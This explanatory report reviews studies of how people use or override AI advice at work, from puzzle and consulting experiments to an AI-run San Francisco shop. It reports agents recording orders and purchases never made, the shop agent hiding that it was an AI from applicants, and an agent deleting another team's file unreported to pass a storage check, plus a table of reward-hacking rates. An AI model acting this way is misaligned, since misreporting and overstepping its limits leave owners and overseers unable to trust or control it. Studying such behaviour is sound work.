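Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but regular users of a chatbot that gave correct answers still got 71.3% right in 30 seconds, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with no time limit. In the second experiment, hurried people who opened the chat were about as likely to follow a wrong answer as unhurried ones, but they were worse at correcting it. People given a wrong answer under the 30-second limit rejected it and solved the puzzle only about 6% of the time.

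About a third of the people in the second experiment opened the chat once or never. They did about as well as people without a chatbot, and their results did not clearly differ according to whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

With a reward and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20%. They also became more willing to accept right ones, so they were not simply growing more suspicious of the chatbot. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. This matters for employers, who can pay for accuracy but can seldom tell a loan officer within seconds whether a decision was right.

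People given a reward and feedback solved more puzzles in every condition, but faulty advice remained about as harmful relative to what they could do alone. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 19 points. Without reward and feedback, the gap was 12 points. The increase may be due to chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

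In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to do so. Wharton Executive Education warns employers that the staff keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it.

It also warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may lose the ability to reason independently. Shaw and Nave's experiments do not test this, because each person took part in only one session.

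### Answering when nobody knows

Shaw and Nave's participants had to solve puzzles, but a manager can also admit to not knowing the answer. A manager asked to forecast sales in a country where the firm has never traded can say that nobody knows yet and pay for market research. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when AI advice is available.

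In five experiments with 3,132 people, researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers written in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

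To give some participants a reason to be careful, the researchers then paid them 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and let them decline questions without penalty. Those with access to AI still declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for those without it. They consulted the AI slightly less often than AI users with no money at stake, and answered 17% of the questions correctly instead of 10%. But people without AI got 33% right with the same incentives. Those with AI were also about twice as confident, with an average rating of 74 out of 100 compared with 38.

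Reminding people of the money before every question modestly raised the share of questions they declined, from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs, and people again hardly ever declined. Letting staff decide whether to ask for advice may therefore do little to keep them willing to admit that they don't know.

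Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no easy way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Several leading models often got these questions right, apart from the hardest one, so someone used to better models could reasonably have expected a good answer.

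The experiments show that people who would otherwise have declined to answer a question will answer it confidently once they have advice. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the advice is and, in business, on what the person would have done instead. A buyer who would have asked the warehouse for last year's returns loses more by accepting an invented figure than a buyer who would have guessed.

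### Consultants and executives

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a trial that was much closer to ordinary work than experiments using logic puzzles or film trivia, which most people have no training in and lose little by getting wrong. The firm gave 758 of its junior consultants tasks that resembled their jobs, and their participation counted towards performance reviews and bonuses. Academics from Harvard, MIT and other universities helped design the trial and analysed the data.

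One group of consultants had to advise the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with people at the company. The task had a right answer, but the researchers made it complicated enough that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would get it wrong on its first attempt. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after half an hour of training.

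Of the consultants working alone, 85% found the right answer. BCG reports that those using GPT-4 did 23% worse. This is a relative figure, so about 65% of them were right. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15% to about 35%.

Many of the consultants told BCG that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. BCG overstates its findings when it writes that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output. About two thirds of those with GPT-4 still gave the right answer, perhaps through their own analysis or by prompting GPT-4 to reconsider. Still, about 20 of every 100 consultants who used GPT-4 got the problem wrong when they could probably have solved it alone.

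The training covered how to prompt GPT-4 and included an example of its faulty reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem. Consultants who took the training did considerably worse than those who did not. BCG suspects the training made them overconfident in their ability to use the tool, but the trial did not test this. A firm would be unwise to assume that a short course with a warning will protect its staff.

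GPT-4 improved consultants' work on the other task, which was to invent a new shoe and plan its launch. Graders who did not know which consultants had used GPT-4 scored the users' work 40% higher on average than the work of consultants without it. About 90% of users improved. Those who had been weakest on a similar task without AI gained the most, but the strongest also did 17% better.

Consultants who changed GPT-4's draft more tended to get lower scores. For each additional 10% by which the final text differed from the draft, it ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality. This is only a correlation, and the consultants who rewrote most may have differed in other ways. But the same person could easily trust GPT-4 on a problem it got wrong and rewrite work it had done well. A rule such as "always check and improve the draft" would have helped with the clothing company but might have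 made the shoe launch worse.

BCG also found 41% less variety among the product ideas of consultants who used GPT-4. The firm might therefore have fewer distinct ideas to choose from, even if each consultant was pleased with a better plan.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well solve the clothing company's problem immediately. AI would then mislead people on different tasks, and probably at a different rate, but consultants might still respond in the same way to a persuasive wrong answer.

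In a later experiment, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, a question with no known answer. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. The discussion group became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

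Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons. ChatGPT relies on past trends, which for Nvidia had been strongly upward, and people may give its answers too much authority. A colleague may be nervous about a share that has already risen a long way, and people in a group may not want to look reckless. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot show which mattered.

The accuracy result is weak evidence because every forecast concerned the same share. A single movement in Nvidia's price determined whether everyone who became more optimistic looked right or wrong, so 300 forecasts were not 300 separate tests of judgement. The shifts in optimism and confidence are more informative, since they do not depend on what the price did next. Testing whether ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters would require forecasts for many companies, including some whose shares had been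 falling.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In the experiments described so far, people knew little about how often the AI was wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua told professional recruiters how accurate their AI was and tested whether a more accurate one would make them less careful.

The argument starts with a simple model in which a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. The recruiter can either follow an AI's signal about this or study the application properly, which takes effort but always leads to the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort reduces that value by *C*, studying the application is worth 1 − *C*. Following the AI is worth the probability that its signal is correct, so the recruiter studies the application only if that probability is below 1 − *C*.

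Suppose that *C* is 0.1. With an AI that leaves the recruiter 85% sure about each candidate, studying every application is worth the effort, and every decision is right. With a better AI that leaves the recruiter 92% sure, studying is no longer worth the effort, and 8% of decisions are wrong. With a perfect AI, every decision is right without any effort. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, the accuracy of the final decisions falls and then rises.

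Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' maths, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

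Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They were also slightly less accurate, as the model predicts, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in accuracy on the interview decision alone, which is what an employer would act on, could easily be due to chance.

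In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates the accuracy of these decisions from Dell'Acqua's regression results. Recruiters with no AI were right 72.3% of the time, those with the worse AI 75.4%, and those with the better AI 74.4%. Both AIs therefore improved the recruiters' decisions on average. Ethan Mollick incorrectly writes in *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

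The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. When a recruiter made the final decision, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. For every 1,000 applications, the recruiters introduced about 106 more errors than they corrected. Collins concludes that they should have deferred to the AI more, and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

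These figures also show a problem with applying the model to the experiment. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, but the real recruiters, working alone, were less accurate than even the worse AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect accuracy is a simplification and argues that the same tension exists without it. But when careful people are right 72% of the time, making them more careful is unlikely to improve on a system that is right 85% of the time, unless they know which cases it gets wrong.

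Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the worse AI, but did worse with the better AI and with the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only if the AI makes enough mistakes for them to catch. Some recruiters overrode even the perfect AI, which was always an error.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The instructions said that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had been performing "well" and had made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the percentages. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it less favourably. Collins expects the finding on time and effort to hold up if the experiment were repeated, but not the difference in accuracy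 between the groups.

Buying a worse AI on this evidence would be rash, and so would removing recruiters from hiring, because the recruiters in the experiment were told to ignore everything except maths. In real hiring, they also have to judge whether an applicant can work with customers or would accept the salary, and there is no survey with the right answers to those questions.

### When people and AI do better together

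The recruiters did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better AI did alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To combine results from tests with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

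Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

If the law or a firm's own policy requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is between that person with and without AI advice, and the advice usually helps. If the firm could let the AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is between the person with AI advice and whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. That comparison is rather demanding, because it assumes that the firm already knows which of the two is better.

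The average also combines two types of task with very different results. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, it did better (*g* = 0.19), but this result is uncertain because it comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two types was statistically significant.

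MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the research, lists forecasting demand and diagnosing patients among the decision tasks, and summarising social-media posts among the creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation often combines work that needs human insight with a lot of routine filling-in that AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

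The larger difference depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it suggested. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves.

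This helps explain why the same employee can review one system well and another poorly. An experienced underwriter who has seen hundreds of warehouses may recognise a bad valuation of one, but not know whether the system's estimate of its flood risk is sensible. A job title is a poor guide to which of these the underwriter can check.

Having the AI explain its advice or state how confident it was, two popular remedies, made no measurable difference on average to how well people did. The results varied greatly between experiments, so an explanation might still help in a particular case.

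The experiments are also dated. Most of them used earlier systems that classified images or predicted outcomes, and the most recent appeared a few months after GPT-4. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it probably outperforms people on more decisions now. If the pattern has held, human review is now more likely to lower accuracy on those decisions than it was in 2023. But people may also have learned to use AI better, and we can't tell from these experiments whether they have.

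In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Researchers had tested this arrangement hundreds of times, but only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI. On average these combinations did better than either alone, with a *g* of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

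## Tests of AI as a business adviser and manager

Experiments in which a person makes the final decision measure both the quality of the AI's advice and how the person uses it. Some researchers have tested the AI on its own. They have asked it for strategic advice, put it in charge of a simulated company and given it a real shop to run in San Francisco.

### Seven strategic choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business trade-offs to large language models. One was between differentiation (offering something that rivals do not) and commoditization (selling a standard product, usually at a low price). Another was between using technology to automate employees' work and using it to help them do the work better (augmentation). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled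 scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and asked the model to choose between two options each time.

The models mostly gave the same recommendations, whatever company the researchers described: differentiation over commoditization, augmentation over automation, and long-term over short-term strategies. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change the recommendation, and adding more detail about the company had little effect. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues warn that such hybrid strategies lack focus, and a firm with money for one factory can't build it for both premium and budget goods.

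Romasanta and colleagues call this pattern "trendslop", because the models seem to recommend whatever is fashionable in management over what suits the company. They attribute it to the training data: people who write about business online tend to use "augmentation" approvingly and "commoditization" as a criticism, and the models learn those associations. This is plausible, but developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may like the same words.

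A forced choice with no known right answer can show that a model favours one option, but not that favouring it is a mistake. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70% of companies. An adviser who recommends it to everyone is right 70% of the time. A consultant who studies each company and chooses correctly 65% of the time gives more varied advice but is wrong more often. Rogelberg writes that the researchers expected varied answers from a model responding to the details of each case. But the answers should vary only if those details ought to change the decision.

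The models' tendency to give the same advice whatever the context is more worrying than which strategies they favour. If a supplier of road salt, whose customers care only about price, and a perfume house both ask for advice, and a model tells both to differentiate, it is probably wrong about one of them. A researcher can therefore find errors without knowing each company's best strategy, as long as the two companies clearly need different ones. A test built from such pairs would answer much of the objection.

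If an adviser gives 100 companies the same answer and is right for 70 of them, it is useless to the other 30, which have no easy way of knowing that the answer is wrong for them. The answer may mention a company's products, customers and city and still be the one every other company gets. Rivals that ask the same question may also make the same mistake.

These findings do not show that a firm would do better to hire consultants. Rogelberg cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue in *The Big Con* that consultants often provide only an "impression of value". Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. They suggest using a model to find more options or blind spots, and arguing against the options it is known to favour before accepting them. Models released since GPT-5 may favour different options, or favour the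 same ones less strongly.

### A simulated chief executive

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* a simulation in which GPT-4o and human players, both students and executives, each ran a virtual car company. GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the game's virtual board fired it sooner than the students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. GPT-4o had pursued growth while conditions were good, whereas the most successful students had avoided large commitments and could change course.

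GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would do. It is still a useful warning about how to score such tests, because a manager who earns slightly more than everyone else for nine years and bankrupts the firm in the tenth would look excellent in a nine-year test. A simulation also contains only the shocks that its designers thought of, and its customers respond to prices according to a formula, which probably makes them easier for a computer to handle than real customers.

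### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, studies AI agents by letting them run real businesses. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how the startup signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna manages it through security cameras, email and a phone line.

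Press reports differ on which model Luna runs on. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models, so attributing Luna's mistakes to either one would be unwise.

Some of those mistakes were small and comical. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently after making a mistake in a location menu. It could not draw its logo the same way twice, so the moon face on the merchandise differs from the one on the wall.

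Some of Luna's other actions would have worried any shop owner. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When hiring, it offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to 15 minutes, and it did not always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put good applicants off. Luna also rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity. Its reason, which a human manager might also have given, was that they had never worked in a shop.

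Luna also made false statements. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions false claims about signing leases and ordering products. An AI system wrote the entry from news reports, so it is weak evidence for the details. But if an agent records an order it never placed, an owner who reads only its reports will think the stock is on its way.

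In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because the staff had no permission to do so. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, sometimes without a reply, and trying payment links that failed, before they bought mugs that arrived broken.

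Even a new shop assistant could have solved this problem by taking the money and writing a receipt. The person in the shop could see two willing customers but had no discretion to act. The way Andon Labs and Luna had arranged the work was partly to blame, because a tablet for taking payments would have saved the sale without any improvement in the AI.

Andon Market has made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) refers to significant financial losses but gives no amount, and an AI system wrote this entry too. Many new boutiques lose money in their first months. To find out how much of the loss Luna caused, Andon Labs would need to compare the results with those of a human manager running a similar shop on the same budget.

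Andon Labs has had more success with simpler businesses. In Project Vend, it worked with Anthropic to have an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. After Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the agent a better model and proper tools for tracking customers and stock, it lost money in far fewer weeks. The agent was still naive about contracts and impostors.

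Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, now doubts that people could run a vending machine much better than AI. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that a shop or café is harder because it involves contractors, staff and city regulators. In a demonstration, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time. The agent did refuse to act on a fake letter that one journalist had made on hotel notepaper to trick it.

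Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This is a sensible test before giving an agent any power, though Petersson's company stands to gain from the idea. The test would also miss some failures. For example, a copy of a shop has no real customers, so its designers have to guess how many would come back the next day after finding the door locked.

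### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, which Andon Labs says sometimes left the shop closed for hours.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. If the employee was late at a steady rate, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift. But Luna's memory no longer contained the policy. The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action for months.

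*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides the lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then reversed its decision. The employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

Staff at Andon Labs eventually intervened. They told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna found the policy, compared it with the employee's record and recommended dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna also suggested giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a person would have to do it. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann writes that Luna itself took the employee through the process, but the other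 accounts agree that people did the firing.

By the definitions above, this was an AI recommendation rather than an automated decision, because people noticed the problem, told Luna where to look, asked the question, approved the answer and acted on it. Andon Labs admits that Luna "needed a nudge", and the nudge was fairly strong, since asking whether someone is "really the right fit" hints at the answer. A fairer test would have been to ask Luna to review every employee, or to report anything that needed attention, and see whether it raised the lateness by itself.

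The human review was also weaker than it sounds. Petersson told reporters that Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and did not think this was one. That is a low standard, and Andon Labs had itself prompted the decision. The reviewers could reasonably have asked whether the employee ever received the formal written warning described in the policy, since Luna's earlier warnings may not have counted as one.

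Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. This is probably true, so Luna's mistake was failing to act. It resembles the omission errors people make when they miss a problem because no alarm goes off. Luna had written the rule and was dealing with the late arrivals as they happened, but it did not connect the two until someone asked. A firm that expects an AI manager to be harsh might therefore prepare for the wrong problem. An unreliable worker's colleagues also suffer when a manager takes no action for months.

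After the dismissal, Luna was too quick to recommend a replacement, who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment. The dismissed employee had turned up late for work, so the recommendation suggests that Luna did not apply what it had just learned to its next decision.

Andon Labs then replayed the same case with other AI models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the policy and the prompt, it shows what the models decide when someone gives them the facts, but not whether a stronger model would have recalled the policy in May, which Luna failed to do.

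Petersson also worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want to work for such managers. Luna's case offers little support for this, since Luna was lenient for months and then applied a published rule to an extreme record. A more revealing test would be a harder case, such as an employee who is late four times in a month because of a sick child. The policy would still call for a formal warning, but a good manager might hesitate to give one. One of Luna's remaining staff told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest they had ever had, although Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes others who found working for an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

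Andon Labs formally employs the staff at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so their livelihoods never depended on Luna alone and the company was responsible for the dismissal. An ordinary employer that copied the arrangement would be just as responsible, but would probably have fewer people watching the agent's logs.

### Agents that cheat

Most of Luna's failures look like forgetfulness or confusion. An AI agent can also cheat by satisfying whatever measures its success without doing the job properly, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks.

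Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeated every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The job would have passed a check that measured only free space.

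The table shows the share of runs in which some of the 20 models cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
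| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

On 1,000 tasks like these, a firm could expect the best model to cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. A firm cannot reliably judge a model by its developer, because Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models, which a firm can download and run on its own computers, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

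Small differences near the top of the table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or of Gemini 4 Neon. The rates also depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. An agent with a sales target and control of the sales records probably has more chances to cheat than one that books meeting rooms. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but some of the companies it ranks also buy private evaluations from it.

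Cheating is a particular problem for a firm that checks its agents by their results, because the firm may give more work to an agent that makes its own figures look good. A lost rota is obvious by the next morning, when nobody opens the shop, but in the storage example the first person to notice the cheating would probably be someone on the other team looking for a missing file.

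## Field experiments and company records on following or overriding AI

Researchers have also studied what happens in real businesses when people follow or override AI recommendations. They have measured sales, profits, how long new employees stay and whether borrowers pay on time.

### The same advice, with different results

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser with 640 small business owners in Kenya, as reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They gave a randomly chosen half free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, with instructions about the kind of business it was advising. For example, it would suggest that an owner who needed capital turn to family, friends or an informal savings group rather than venture capital. The other owners got a standard business guide, which only one person in the whole trial later mentioned.

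The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been trading for a year. Monthly profits mostly fell between about $15 and $340. The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began.

On average, the assistant made no clear difference to performance, which rose by 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been below the median beforehand did about 8% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses, but only that stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The gain is less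 certain than the loss because the confidence interval for the stronger group included zero.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the messages between the owners and the AI. Weaker owners sent 18.6 messages on average and stronger owners sent 15.5, on similar subjects. A computer model used the owners' messages to classify them as weaker or stronger and was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the AI's replies.

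Each owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they adopted. Among weaker owners, about 51% of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39% of those without it. Stronger owners used the assistant to find changes that suited their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

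A discount can easily do harm. A trader who buys milk at 50 shillings and sells it at 60 earns 10 on each unit. At 55, the trader earns 5 and has to sell twice as much to make the same profit.

In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers tell managers that the key factor was whether an owner had the judgement to distinguish good advice from bad. This is plausible, but they divided the owners by past revenue and profit and never measured judgement. The stronger owners probably also had more money, which they would need to buy gaming accessories but not to cut prices. Two months may also be long enough to record an advertisement's cost but too short to count all the customers it brought in.

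Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation. In a February 2024 draft, they attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but the later analysis found no such difference in the questions. They arrived at both explanations by searching the data after they knew the result, so the split between the groups deserves more confidence than any explanation for it.

The weakest consultants in the Boston Consulting Group trial gained the most from GPT-4 when they planned a shoe launch. They had one defined task, and GPT-4's draft was good. The Kenyan business owners had to decide which problem to tackle and which suggestions to ignore, and struggling owners may be the least able to do that.

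### Better ideas and worse choices at Procter & Gamble

A larger company got clearer gains from the same model. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran a one-day online workshop for staff at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. They analysed the work of 791 people on real problems from their own business units, such as ideas for new products or packaging. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, and the researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used it.

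Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (about 10%) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (about 10%). One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. It is less certain that AI helps pairs, because the difference between pairs with and without it could be due to chance.

AI also helped people work outside their speciality. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

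Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would give 20%. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because their ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that AI praised whatever people suggested, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone. A company might get the better ideas without the poorer choices by asking colleagues who had not used the AI to pick among them.

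AI users at Procter & Gamble were about 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. They did not become overconfident, as the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's experiments did.

The results are good evidence that AI improved the proposals, but other things may have contributed. AI users received an extra hour of training on the tool, and their proposals were more than twice as long. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, so the evaluators were probably not rewarding length alone. Nobody measured whether the ideas sold, and four of the authors work for Procter & Gamble.

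The study appeared in June 2026, but the workshops ran between May and July 2024. A current model might also be able to choose among the ideas, which would make people's poorer choices matter less.

### Buyers who kept the car parts

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from older, simpler tools that predict one thing, such as demand for a product, and cannot discuss the prediction. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a tool that an American retailer of replacement car parts built to recommend which products its shops should stop stocking. The tool forecast demand for each item in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The company's buyers could reject its recommendations, and did so more than half the time.

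Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha helped the retailer test whether the buyers were right. For 12 months, randomly selected shops ignored the buyers' overrides and removed the products as the tool recommended, while other shops followed the overrides. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

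Buyers' overrides of the tool raised profits by more than 23% on products that were new to the market, according to George Mason University. They lowered profits on established and declining products, which made up most of the range. If new products had accounted for a tenth of profits, letting buyers override the tool only for those products would have raised total profits by about 2.3%.

Kesavan and Kushwaha explain that the tool has no sales history for a new part, while buyers can ask people who know. Dealerships handle repairs while a car is under warranty, and they buy parts directly from manufacturers. A buyer with a friend at a parts maker can therefore learn which new parts are wearing out before the retailer has sold any. In interviews, the researchers found that such conversations happen all the time.

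A simpler explanation may be that the tool recommended removing new products too soon. Every override in this trial kept a product that the tool had recommended removing, so a rule that protected all new products for their first year might have produced much of the gain without anyone phoning a supplier. To tell the two explanations apart, the retailer could compare the new products that buyers chose to keep with others that it kept at random.

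The trial is still unusually convincing because the retailer recorded what the buyers wanted and then ignored it in some shops. Most firms see the result of an override but not what would have happened without it.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

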